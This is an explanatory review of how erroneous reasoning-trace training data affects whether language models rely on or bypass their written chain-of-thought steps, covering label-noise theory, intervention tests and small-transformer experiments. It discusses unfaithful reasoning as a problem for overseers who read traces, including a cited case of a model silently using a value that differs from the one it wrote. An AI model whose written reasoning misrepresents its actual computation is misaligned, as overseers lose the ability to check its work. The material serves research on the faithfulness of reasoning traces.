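# How errors in reasoning-trace training data affect whether models follow or bypass their written steps

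## Reasoning traces as training data, and what it means to follow or bypass a step

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the series of steps a language model writes between a question and its final answer. Asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 centimetres, a model might write that the hypotenuse is √169 = 13, add 5 + 12 + 13, and answer 30. Developers train other models on large collections of these traces, many of which contain wrong steps.

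A model trained on reasoning traces that contain errors may learn to make the same errors. It may also learn to write out steps but get the answer some other way. A model follows a step when it computes the answer from that step, so that changing the step changes the answer. It bypasses a step when it computes the answer directly from the question, without using the written step. Researchers disagree about whether the share of wrong steps in the training data determines whether a model follows or bypasses its steps.

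### How models learn from traces

Most language-model training is next-token prediction. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and training adjusts its parameters to make the token that came next more probable. Pretraining uses a large mixture of text with worked solutions scattered through it. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open family of models, the share of mathematics and code rose from about 15% of the text tokens to about 41% in the last main stage of continued pretraining.

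Supervised fine-tuning applies the same exercise to chosen examples. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, write the quantity that training minimises as

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x)\right]$$

where x is the question, y is the target text, and π is the probability the model gives to each token of y, given the question and the tokens before it. For reasoning data, y is a trace followed by an answer. A false step counts in this sum exactly as a true one does. Nor does the formula fix where the answer comes from: when the model predicts the answer, it has both the question and the trace in view and can use either. Yu and colleagues think that training on long traces "compels the model to internalize intrinsic causal structures". The formula alone does not support that, because a model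 that works the answer out from the question can reach the same loss.

Distillation is fine-tuning a student model on traces that a teacher model wrote. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual recipe, in which developers sample several traces per problem, use a correctness filter to keep those that end in the right answer, and fine-tune on them. *Ministral 3* (2026), which presents a family of small models, instead describes a light filter on reasoning traces that removes bad formatting, heavy repetition and unwanted switches of language. Both Apertus 1.5 and Ministral 3 were fine-tuned first and then trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training rewards the good ones.

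The term "process supervision" is confusing because it covers training on written reasoning steps and training on labels that mark steps as right or wrong. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used both in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They fine-tuned a model to produce the human-written solutions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They also asked annotators to mark the first major mistake in model-written solutions, and used the resulting labels to train a process reward model, which scores steps. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) released 800,000 step labels with *Let's Verify Step by Step*. A model trained on written solutions learns to write the wrong steps they contain, whereas a wrong label trains the reward model to approve a bad step or reject a good one, and affects the model that solves problems only through the reward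 model's scores.

### Where wrong steps come from

Teacher models make mistakes in the traces they write. Filtering for *MMFineReason* (2026), a dataset of distilled traces for questions with images, removed roughly 20% of the teacher's output as possibly hallucinated or incorrect. The error rate found depends heavily on who checks the steps. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a language model flagged 17.3% of a teacher's steps on medical exam questions as wrong, while a clinical expert who reviewed a small blinded sample flagged 2.4% of the teacher's steps.

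Those figures are percentages of steps, whereas the step error rate is the percentage of training traces with at least one wrong or corrupted intermediate step. If every trace had seven steps and errors were independent, about one trace in six would contain an error when 2.4% of steps were wrong, and nearly three in four would when 17.3% were wrong.

A correctness filter also keeps traces that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited mathematics graduate students with competition experience to check how two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, had solved 146 competition problems. The models got 117 answers right, and the checkers found the reasoning sound in 49.6% of those. None of the 13 right answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems came with a sound solution. Most training problems are easier,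 so the 49.6% rate can't be assumed to hold for an ordinary dataset. *Shape of Thought* (2025) also points out that a trace with a wrong final answer can still contain many correct steps.

Human writers make mistakes too. *KisMATH* (2025) reports 11 wrong reference answers and 9 ambiguous questions among 1,000 problems from the GSM8K test set. Errors in the question need a separate measure, the prompt error rate, which is the share of training examples in which someone has corrupted the question so that it no longer matches the answer.

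Finally, some teacher models already know the answer when they write their traces. Lee and colleagues explain that when sampling yields no correct trace, a common fix is to show the model the right answer and ask for working that reaches it, which produces an answer-conditioned trace. For one baseline, *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) gave GPT-5-mini each question with its correct answer, asked for a summary of the steps between them, and obtained 2,408 traces for 2,674 examples. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), the teacher uses the correct answer to repair a student's failed draft and is instructed never to mention that the answer was supplied, so a later reader of the dataset would have trouble telling that it was. An answer-conditioned trace can be free of false steps, and it passes a correctness filter almost automatically because the teacher was given the correct answer.

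### Local and propagating errors

Wrong steps also differ in what happens after them. Take 3 × 4 + 5 − 2, and suppose the writer gets the multiplication wrong:

- Correct: 3 × 4 = 12, then 12 + 5 = 17, then 17 − 2 = 15.
- Local error: 3 × 4 = 13, then 12 + 5 = 17, then 17 − 2 = 15.
- Propagating error: 3 × 4 = 13, then 13 + 5 = 18, then 18 − 2 = 16.

An error in a reasoning trace can be local, meaning a wrong token or line that does not affect later steps, or propagating, meaning a wrong value that later steps build on. *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data* (Havrilla and Iyer, 2024) creates both kinds. Its "static" noise flips digits or deletes lines after a program has produced the whole trace. Its "dynamic" noise corrupts a value during the computation, which changes the later steps that depend on it.

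The two kinds of error should push a model in opposite directions. In the propagating example, the later lines use the 13, so the trace demonstrates following a step even though its final answer is wrong. In the local example, the later lines ignore the 13, so the trace is a small demonstration of bypassing. A filter for correct final answers would discard the propagating trace and keep the local one. The prediction that the two kinds of error have opposite effects rests only on the definitions, and experiments are needed to show whether models respond this way.

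### Accuracy, validity and reliance

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, use an example small enough to take apart:

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → −1

(They count modulo 97, so their answer is 96. Ordinary arithmetic gives −1.)

Answer accuracy is whether the final answer is right, and −1 is. Trace validity is whether the written steps are a correct derivation of the answer, whatever the model computed internally. This trace is valid, since 2 × 9 is 18 and 18 − 19 is −1. Causal reliance is how strongly the answer depends on the written steps, and nobody can read that off the page. To find out, someone has to alter the step. Replace the 18 with 25 and ask the model to finish:

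| Step the model sees | Answer if it follows the step | Answer if it bypasses the step |
|---|---|---|
| 18 − 19 | −1 | −1 |
| 25 − 19 | 6 | −1 |

The first row shows why a correct answer after a correct step is no evidence that the model relied on the step. If f₁ is the rule that turns the question into the step and f₂ is the rule that turns the step into the answer, a model that follows the step computes f₂(written step), while a model that bypasses it computes f₂(f₁(question)). When the written step is correct, it equals f₁(question), so both calculations give the same answer, and testing more such questions does not help. Wang and colleagues note that training on error-free traces has the same limitation, because following and bypassing both fit the data perfectly.

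In the second row, the model that follows its written steps gets the question wrong. An experimenter who plants false steps and reports only accuracy will therefore mistake bypassing for robustness.

Accuracy and validity can also diverge in practice. Uesato and colleagues compared a model trained only on whether its final answers were right with one fine-tuned on human-written steps. Their final-answer error rates were close, at 23.5% and 22.3%, but among traces that reached the right answer, annotators found at least one bad step in 19.8% of the first model's and 11.4% of the second's. Both figures are rough because the annotators often disagreed. Jiang and colleagues found that after distillation their student's accuracy, by majority vote over 64 samples, rose from 74.7% to 84.4%, but the share of its steps that the judge marked wrong also rose, from 30.6% to 50.3%. They say this audit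 checks whether a step is safe to read, not whether the model used it.

Occasionally, the trace alone is enough to show that a model bypassed a written step, without any intervention. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that miscalculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 when it should be 13, then adds up the perimeter using 13, which did not come from the written 16, and never mentions the change.

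### Intervention tests

The general method is to alter the written steps, let the model answer, and count how often the answer changes. The standard early reference is Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight multiple-choice tasks and altered its traces in four ways. They cut the trace short and asked for the answer at once, put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there, had a language model reword the trace, or replaced the trace with rows of dots.

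Reliance varied widely by task. The trace changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Putting dots in place of the trace did not improve accuracy, and rewording the trace barely reduced it, which is evidence against the ideas that the benefit comes from extra computing time or from information hidden in the phrasing. Reliance also did not track how much the traces helped. LogiQA, a logic exam, showed the second-highest reliance, although traces raised accuracy there by about one point. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did, perhaps because the larger model could already answer without the reasoning.

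Lanham and colleagues could not independently observe what the model was actually computing, which they list as a key limitation. Later experiments have kept the basic design. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), for instance, replaces the trace with an ellipsis or edits it to imply the opposite answer.

If a model's answer stays the same after an error is planted in its reasoning, the model may have bypassed the step, or it may have noticed the error and fixed it in writing. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) uses 100 competition problems, each with one subtle error planted in the opening of its solution, to see whether models carry the error forward or recover. A model that sees "25 − 19", writes that 2 × 9 is really 18, and answers −1 may well be following its own corrected step. To tell whether a model bypassed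 the step or corrected it, the tester has to read what the model writes after the edit or make it answer immediately.

A changed answer is better evidence, but Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) argue in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* that text edits overstate how much a model relies on its steps. They gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, chains of lookups over invented facts and worked out in advance which answer each altered step should produce. Editing a step's text produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases. Activation patching, which leaves the text unchanged but copies in the model's internal activity from a run where the step named something else, produced it in 76.9%. Some of the gap may exist because patching doesn't always work, however. When they patched the underlying fact in the question, only 83% of answers flipped.

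This matters most to people who read traces to oversee models. If a model bypasses "18 − 19", a reviewer who checks and approves that line has not checked the computation that produced the −1. The same problem affects a reviewer looking for signs of deception in a trace the model did not use. Yet many papers rely on traces. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning and estimate that 21.7% base a method or a safety argument on the trace reflecting the model's actual computation. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did so. Cleaning up the training data would make traces more reliable evidence of that computation only if it also made models use them.

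There are four views on whether a model trained on reasoning traces will follow its written steps. Wang and colleagues argue, from experiments with small models on modular arithmetic, that a model follows its steps until the error rate in its training traces exceeds a critical level, beyond which it bypasses them. Havrilla and Iyer's results support the view that models tolerate most wrong steps, provided the errors stay local. A more sceptical view is that even correct traces do not ensure that a model relies on its steps. This view has some support from Wadhwa and colleagues (2024), cited by Jiang and colleagues, who found that the gains from distillation persisted when the teacher's rationales were shuffled. Lee and colleagues emphasise how a trace was written. In their experiments, students trained on traces that reached the right answer did worse if the teacher could already see the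 answer it was working toward.

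## What label-noise theory predicts about wrong steps

Learning theorists have studied wrong training labels since the 1980s. Their main result is that a learner with enough examples can still find the true rule if the errors are random and the right label stays more common than the wrong one. This result applies only partly to reasoning traces, because a model learns to write each step and can then use that step to work out the answer. A wrong step can therefore harm both how the model writes steps and how it uses them.

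### Random label flips

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, describe a customs official learning to spot smugglers. The official searches travellers, records who was carrying contraband, and picks a rule from a fixed list of candidates. With enough accurate records, any rule that agrees with all of them will probably be good enough. A single mistaken record can make this method fail, because there may no longer be a rule on the list that agrees with every record.

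Angluin and Laird instead choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest records. Suppose each record has a probability η of showing the wrong label, with η below one half. A rule that misjudges a fraction d of travellers will then disagree with the records at the rate

$$\eta + (1-2\eta)\,d$$

The true rule has d = 0 and disagrees at the rate η, while every other rule disagrees more often. Random flips therefore keep the rules in the same order but shrink the gaps between them by a factor of 1 − 2η, and it takes more examples to tell apart rules that are closer together. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives a number of examples that is always enough:

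$$m \ge \frac{2}{\tau^{2}(1-2\eta)^{2}}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

Here N is the number of candidate rules, τ is the error the learner is willing to accept, and δ is the chance of ending up with a worse rule than that. Angluin and Laird's official accepts an error of 0.2 and wants to be 98% sure. With 1,000 candidate rules, the formula gives:

| Flip rate η | Cost factor 1/(1 − 2η)² | Travellers to search |
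|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 576 |
| 0.1 | 1.56 | 900 |
| 0.3 | 6.25 | 3,598 |
| 0.45 | 100 | 57,565 |

At η = 0.5, the records contain no information. Better algorithms can't remove the factor by which noise increases the number of records needed, since *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves a lower bound that contains this factor even for quantum learners. But the official doesn't need to know η in advance, because the rate at which the best rule disagrees with the records is an estimate of η.

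Sometimes one label flips more often than the other. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, handle this by changing the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. If ℓ(t, y) is the loss for predicting t when the label is y (+1 or −1), and ρ with subscript y is the probability that a true label y flips, they replace ℓ with

$$\tilde\ell(t,y)=\frac{(1-\rho_{-y})\,\ell(t,y)-\rho_{y}\,\ell(t,-y)}{1-\rho_{+1}-\rho_{-1}}$$

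When both flip rates are 0.3, the corrected loss is 1.75 times the loss on the label shown, minus 0.75 times the loss on the opposite label. The corrected loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the loss on the true labels. On a synthetic dataset, the paper's methods stayed above 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted.

The correction requires the flip rates, or at least a way to tune them. For a reasoning trace, these rates would be how often each possible wrong step replaces each right one, which nobody knows. The theory fits the right-or-wrong labels used to train process reward models much better than it fits the traces themselves.

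### Noisy labels and neural networks

Two studies of image classifiers from 2017 suggested that much of the classical guarantee carries over to neural networks, even though a network isn't limited to a short list of rules and can have enough parameters to memorise its whole training set, wrong labels included.

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added more and more randomly labelled ones. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, their network still reached 91% accuracy with 100 random labels for every clean one. About 11 labels in every 101 were correct, compared with 10.1 if every label were random. More noise required more clean data to reach the same accuracy. Reaching 90% took about 2,000 clean labels with 10 random labels for each, and about 10,000 with 50. Skewing the noise toward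 particular wrong digits did little harm until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one.

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, studied the order in which networks learn. They trained a network for a single pass over the data from 100 different starting points. With real images, the network classified some examples correctly almost every time and others almost never, as you would expect if it learned shared patterns first. With random data, the examples differed much less. The networks could eventually memorise noise, but they learned simple patterns first. On MNIST, a noisy training set also required a larger network, and Arpit and colleagues suspect that the extra capacity lets a network store the noisy examples without disturbing what it has learned from the rest.

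*On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) points out that earlier researchers had no rigorous explanation for why networks learn simple patterns before they fit noise. Theorists know more about deep linear networks, a simplified kind that they can analyse. These networks learn the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs first and fit noise late in training. More recently, Wang and colleagues found that small transformers trained on arithmetic traces also learn the simpler rule first, which in their task means following the written step.

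If wrong steps were only wrong labels, then, a developer could mostly deal with them by collecting more traces.

### A step is both a target and an input

A corrupted copy of the earlier trace 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → −1 might have 25 − 19 as its middle step.

While the model is learning to write the step, the 25 is a wrong target. Random replacements are spread over all the possible numbers, while the 18 recurs, so the errors tend to cancel. Wang and colleagues' task has 97 possible numbers. If half of all steps contained a random number, the right number would still appear 50.5% of the time and each wrong one about 0.5%. Even with random numbers in 90% of steps, the right one would appear 10.9% of the time and each wrong one 0.9%. With this many alternatives, the limit on errors is no longer one half, because the right step only has to be more common than any single wrong one.

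Next-token training, however, teaches a model to match the frequencies in its training data. A model that always writes its most likely step would write 18, but one that samples from its learned probabilities would write wrong steps about as often as they appear in that data.

When the model is learning to give the answer, the same 25 is a wrong input. The step implies 6, but the training answer is −1. Extra traces only give the model a better estimate of how often the step is misleading, and don't cancel out the mismatch.

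Theorists have long treated wrong inputs as a separate problem from wrong labels, and usually a harder one. Angluin and Laird warn that their noise model doesn't cover a faulty transmission line that garbles the example as well as its label. Goldman and Sloan (1991), in *The Difficulty of Random Attribute Noise*, studied rules that check whether several yes-or-no attributes all hold. A learner can cope if every attribute flips at the same rate below one half, but if each attribute has its own rate, no algorithm can tolerate more than a small amount of noise. The worst case is an adversary who can replace whole examples at random moments. Diochnos gives the classic proof that a learner with a target error rate of τ can't tolerate a rate of such malicious noise of τ/(1 + τ) or more. A learner aiming for 95% accuracy therefore fails once about 4.8% of its examples are malicious, whereas it could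 tolerate any rate of random label flips below 50%.

Wrong inputs aren't always worse than wrong labels in practice. Angluin and Laird cite experiments by Quinlan in which wrong labels generally did more harm than wrong input attributes. Rolnick and colleagues found that adding images of pure static, with random labels, did no harm.

In the classical problems, a learner has only the corrupted input, but a language model working through a reasoning trace can also use the earlier text. When it reaches the incorrect "25 − 19", it still has "2 × 9 − 19" in context.

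### When the question and the step disagree

How much should a model trust the step, and how much the question? Start with a correct question, step and answer. With probability ε₁, the prompt error rate, replace a number in the question with a random one. Independently, with probability ε₂, the step error rate, replace the number in the step. Leave the answer alone. Wang and colleagues build their training data this way. With ε₁ = 0.01 and ε₂ = 0.10, a thousand traces would on average divide up like this:

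| Question | Step | Probability | Traces per 1,000 | What leads to the training answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) | 891 | Both |
| Intact | Corrupted | (1 − ε₁)ε₂ | 99 | The question |
| Corrupted | Intact | ε₁(1 − ε₂) | 9 | The step |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | ε₁ε₂ | 1 | Neither |

(This ignores the occasional random replacement that happens to leave the answer unchanged.)

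The 891 intact traces can't teach the model which to trust. All the evidence comes from the traces where the question and the step imply different answers. There the odds in favour of the question are

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon_1)\,\varepsilon_2}{\varepsilon_1\,(1-\varepsilon_2)}$$

which here is 99 to 9, or 11 to 1. A model that always followed the step would miss 100 of the 1,000 training answers, and one that always bypassed it would miss 10.

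Following misses a fraction ε₂ of the answers and bypassing misses a fraction ε₁. If training only minimised loss, a model would switch from following to bypassing when ε₂ rose above ε₁. When both rates are 0.10, for example, the answer matches only the question in 90 traces per thousand and only the step in another 90, so neither strategy has an advantage. On this account, the critical error rate for steps depends on how many questions are corrupted. A step error rate of 5% would be harmless if 10% of the questions were corrupted, but it would favour bypassing if only 1% were.

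The switch may look sharper in some tests than in others, because a model's most likely answer flips abruptly as ε₂ passes ε₁ while its probabilities change gradually. Loss is lowest when those probabilities match the frequencies in the data. At ε₁ = 0.01 and ε₂ = 0.10, the ideal model would therefore put about 91% on the question's answer and 8% on the step's when the two disagree. At equal rates of 0.10, it would put about 47% on each. Wang and colleagues did find that models trained at equal rates ended in a mixed state.

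Near the switching point, the classical factor by which label noise multiplies the number of examples needed becomes important again. Suppose a learner only has to decide whether the question or the step is more reliable. Each trace in which exactly one of them is corrupted counts as a vote for the other, and votes for the less reliable one act as label noise. If the two corruption rates are 0.01 and 0.10, 8.3% of the votes are wrong and the factor is 1.4. If they are 0.09 and 0.10, 47% are wrong and the factor is nearly 300. So even a perfect loss minimiser could take a long time to switch if the two rates were close.

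Low error rates also weaken the pressure to bypass the written step, because the question and the step rarely disagree. With ε₁ = 0.001 and ε₂ = 0.002, the odds still favour the question by 2 to 1 when they disagree, but that happens in only about 0.3% of traces. Bypassing would therefore improve training accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point. That gain might be too small to change a model that had already learned to follow the step.

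When both rates are zero, following and bypassing the written steps give the same loss, so something else must determine which one the model learns. The findings on simple patterns suggest that this may be simplicity. Following takes one operation (18 − 19) and bypassing takes two (2 × 9 − 19), so a network that learns simpler rules first should start by following.

### What the prediction assumes

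KisMATH counts just under 1% of GSM8K's questions as ambiguous, while even the clinical expert's low count of teacher errors would mean a wrong step in about one trace in six. These figures come from different kinds of data, so the comparison is rough. But if steps in ordinary datasets are wrong much more often than questions, the theory, taken literally, predicts that a model that only minimises loss will bypass its written steps almost everywhere.

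That conclusion depends on the model being able to answer the question directly, which it probably can for 2 × 9 − 19 but often can't for a competition problem. Suppose direct calculation fails on a fraction r of intact questions. Bypassing then misses a fraction ε₁ + (1 − ε₁)r of the answers, which is 40.6% when ε₁ = 0.01 and r = 0.4. Following would remain better until about two traces in five had a corrupted step, provided the model could carry out the remaining steps reliably. A model should therefore keep using its written steps at higher error rates when the question is harder to answer directly.

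The derivation also assumes that every step error is local. Errors that propagate are instead evidence for following the written step. At ε₁ = 0.01 and ε₂ = 0.10, the odds favour following the step once about 45% of the step errors propagate. Two datasets with the same step error rate could therefore have opposite effects, with one pushing a model to follow its written steps and the other pushing it to bypass them.

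Finally, the errors have to be random and independent of each other, and real mistakes often have a pattern. Angluin and Laird give an example with two kinds of item, a and b, that both belong in the category. Item a makes up 10% of the examples and has the wrong label 60% of the time, while b makes up 90% and has the wrong label 48% of the time. The true rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. A false rule that leaves out a disagrees with only 47.2%, so a learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements will choose the false one, even though fewer than half the labels are wrong overall. Similarly, if a teacher model usually drops the minus sign in one kind of problem, its student will learn to drop it too, however rare such problems are in the dataset.

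Systematic errors may do less than random errors to discourage a model from using its steps. If a teacher always writes products one too high, such as 13 for 3 × 4, but still gives correct final answers, the wrong product carries the same information as the right one. A student can learn to subtract one before going on. Changing the written number would then change the student's answer, so causal reliance would be high even though every trace was invalid.

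Errors can also cluster in certain kinds of step. Suppose 5% of questions, 1% of additions and 40% of long multiplications are corrupted. When a step and its question disagree, the odds favour the step by about 5 to 1 for additions and the question by almost 13 to 1 for multiplications. If a model could do both kinds of calculation directly, its best policy would be to follow the written additions and bypass the written multiplications. An average step error rate would not accurately describe either kind of step.

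### Recent theory on learning from traces

The newest theory of reasoning traces mostly assumes that the traces are correct. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) compares a learner trained on every step from a single flawless reasoner with a learner trained only on the final answers. The number of examples the first learner needs doesn't depend on the length of the traces. For the second, it can grow in proportion to the length, or at almost any slower rate, depending on the problem. A model that bypasses its steps is in much the same position as the second learner, so long traces may discourage bypassing because learning to answer without the steps takes so many more examples.

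Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, study learning from the traces of several reasoners. In their model, every reasoner is correct and reaches the same answers, but by different steps. For some problems, efficient learning is impossible with traces from even two reasoners, assuming that certain cryptographic problems are hard, although traces from either one alone would be easy to learn from.

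The difficulty can come from how the questions were divided between reasoners. A learner that knows who wrote each trace can train a separate predictor for each reasoner. But it may have no efficient way to tell which predictor to use for a new question, and a predictor trained on one reasoner's questions isn't guaranteed to work on the other's. Joshi and colleagues compare this to MathInstruct, a training set that pools 13 smaller collections, where similar math questions come with a worded derivation in one collection and a computer program in another.

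These worst-case results show that traces with no wrong steps aren't guaranteed to be useful, which gives some theoretical support to the view that how a trace was written matters as well as whether it is correct. But the results apply to specially constructed problems, and they don't show that ordinary mixed datasets are unlearnable. They also concern only whether the final answers are right, and don't measure whether the model relies on its written steps to reach them.

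Joshi and colleagues also prove that the problem has remedies. If the learner can choose during training which questions to send to which reasoner, it can reach any accuracy with a fixed number of traces from each. When the collection mixes reasoners and doesn't record who wrote each trace, a small subset from a single reasoner can be enough for efficient learning even where a far larger unsorted pool is not.

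## The view that bypassing begins above a critical error rate

Wang and colleagues tested whether a model relies on the question or the written step when the two disagree. They trained small transformers on arithmetic traces with known error rates, then altered the steps the models wrote and observed the answers. The critical step error rate they found depends on how many questions are corrupted, on how much harder the question is than the step, and probably on how long training lasts.

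### The arithmetic task

Each training example has a question with two operations, a step with one operation left, and an answer, as in 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → −1. All arithmetic is modulo 97. Every number, operator and arrow is one token. Training computes the loss only from the first arrow onward, so the model learns to write the step and the answer but not the question.

Wang and colleagues put random numbers into the question at the prompt error rate ε₁ and into the step at the step error rate ε₂, but leave the answer unchanged. Every step error is therefore local, so the critical rate they find applies only to local errors.

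They used 2,000,000 examples and trained each model for 62,500 steps. Each model has three layers and roughly 600,000 parameters, small enough to train in about 50 minutes on one graphics processor, so they could train a new one for each combination of error rates.

For a given pair of operators, there are 97³ = 912,673 possible questions but only 97² = 9,409 possible steps. In two million examples, a particular question therefore appears once or twice, and a particular step a hundred times or more. The rule for getting the answer from the step is shorter than the rule for getting it from the question, and the model sees far more examples of each case the shorter rule covers.

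### Measuring reliance

Their main measure is the interventional non-flip rate, the share of answers that stay the same when someone alters the step. The model reads a question q and writes its own step s. The experimenters replace s with an altered step s̃ and check whether the model's most likely answer has changed:

$$\text{INR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left\{\arg\max_{a}\,p(a\mid q_i,s_i)=\arg\max_{a}\,p(a\mid q_i,\tilde s_i)\right\}$$

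The term 1{·} equals 1 when the two answers to a question match and 0 otherwise, and n is the number of test questions. The score ranges from 0 for a model that always follows its step to 1 for a model that always bypasses it.

The non-flip rate looks only at the top answer. A companion measure, interventional distribution sensitivity, compares all the answer probabilities before and after the edit:

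$$\text{IDS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid q_i,s_i)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot\mid q_i,\tilde s_i)\big)$$

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here a high score means the model relies strongly on the step.

Two more measures, called reasoning inconsistency ratios, need no intervention. Both count the traces in which the model wrote a wrong step and still gave the right answer. One divides that count by the number of wrong steps, the other by the number of right answers. They can detect bypassing only when the model makes mistakes of its own, and they can mislead when more than one step would have been correct.

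### Where reliance collapses

Wang and colleagues varied the prompt error rate from 0.01 to 0.5 and the step error rate from zero to 0.9. The models relied heavily on their steps when there were no errors, and still did when the step error rate was slightly above the prompt error rate. When the step error rate rose further, the non-flip rate rose sharply, and edits to the step hardly affected the answer. Repeating the sweep with a modulus of 83 gave the same pattern.

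Corrupting more questions raised the critical rate, as the odds derivation predicts, but it also left fewer of the models' traces correct from start to finish.

These thresholds are approximate because the experiments tested only a few error rates. One grid used step error rates of 0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. With 1% of questions corrupted, the model bypasses its steps when 10% of steps are wrong, but the next lower rate tested was 1%, so the switch could occur anywhere between 1% and 10%. The switch also looks abrupt partly because the measure records only the top answer.

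The boundary moves between runs as well. With ε₁ fixed at 0.1, Wang and colleagues mapped which strategy the model was using at each step error rate and each point in training. They did this for three training sets drawn from the same distribution with different random seeds. The maps differed substantially, in when each switch came and sometimes in which strategy the model ended with. All three showed the same general tendency, with more wrong steps and more training both pushing the model toward bypassing. (One sentence in the paper names corrupted questions as the cause, but these maps hold the prompt error rate fixed, and the other experiments show that corrupted questions favour following.)

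Longer training encourages bypassing, so the critical step error rate may exceed the prompt error rate only temporarily. The models that kept following their written steps when those were slightly less reliable than the questions had trained for 62,500 training steps, and some might have switched to bypassing later. A critical rate measured at one checkpoint therefore might not hold at the next.

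### A preference for the simpler rule

Wang and colleagues attribute the reliance they observed to simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules first. On this account, a model starts out following its written steps because that rule is easier to learn, and it stops only when errors in the steps hurt its performance enough.

If that is right, making the direct route harder should raise the critical rate. They tested this by changing the question to the form (a + b) × c − d, so that an example might read:

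(2 + 3) × 4 − 7 → 20 − 7 → 13

Following the written steps still takes one operation, but bypassing them now takes three instead of two. As predicted, the step error rate had to be higher before these models switched to bypassing.

The result doesn't show that the number of operations determines the critical rate, because Wang and colleagues also reduced the modulus from 97 to 29. This kept the number of possible questions similar (29⁴ = 707,281) but cut the number of possible steps from 9,409 to 841. Following became easier to learn at the same time as bypassing became harder, and either change could have raised the critical rate. Both explanations fit the general idea that the model prefers whichever rule is easier.

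Another possibility is that models rely on the step because it comes right before the answer. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues swapped the question and the step in error-free data:

| Layout | Question given | Step the model writes | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 × 9 − 19 | 18 − 19 | −1 |
| Swapped | 18 − 19 | 2 × 9 − 19 | −1 |

The experimenters altered the short expression in both layouts. The answer depended on it almost equally, with a sensitivity score of 24.7 in the original layout and 26.0 in the swapped one. The model used the simpler expression in both positions, so position can't explain the preference.

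The swapped model was trained only on correct steps, yet it worked out its answer from the question and did not use the expression it had written. So a step error rate of zero is not enough to make a model follow its steps. The steps also have to make the remaining work easier. Most steps in a worked solution do, but a trace can also contain lines that restate the question at greater length or expand an expression, and this result suggests that a model may learn to write such lines without using them.

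According to the paper's text, the inconsistency ratios in this experiment fell from 1 to 0 after the swap, but its table shows them rising from 0 to 1.00 and 0.99. The table's direction makes sense, but the high ratios are weak evidence of bypassing. Modulo 97, 96 pairs of numbers have a product of 18, so a model asked to expand 18 − 19 could correctly write any of them and would match the reference expression only about 1% of the time. Nearly every right answer would then follow a step marked wrong, which would produce a ratio of about 0.99. The case for bypassing in the swapped layout therefore depends on the intervention.

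Zhong hypothesizes more broadly from these experiments that training on reasoning traces with few errors may turn a model that matches patterns into one that reasons causally. Zhong says this is untested outside the synthetic task. Even within the task, clean traces produced causal reliance on the written step in the usual layout but none after the swap. The results better fit a narrower hypothesis, that clean traces preserve a model's initial preference for the easier rule, which happens to use the step in the usual layout.

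### Four phases of training

Wang and colleagues also followed one model through training, with 1% of questions and 10% of steps corrupted. At each checkpoint they compared its answer probabilities with three reference patterns: all the probability on the step's answer, all on the question's answer, and, for traces where the two disagree, an even spread over all 97 numbers. The model went through four phases.

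- **Format.** Within about 1,000 training steps, the model learns where the operators and arrows go.
- **Following.** It computes the answer from the written step. The non-flip rate falls to its minimum and accuracy reaches about 90%.
- **Mixed.** When the question and the step agree, the model gives their shared answer. When they disagree, it spreads its probability almost evenly over all possible answers. Accuracy stays flat.
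- **Bypassing.** It computes the answer from the question. The non-flip rate rises toward 1 and accuracy reaches about 99%.

The two accuracy levels follow from the error rates of 10% for steps and 1% for questions. Someone who watched only the accuracy curve would see steady improvement and miss that the written steps had stopped determining the answer.

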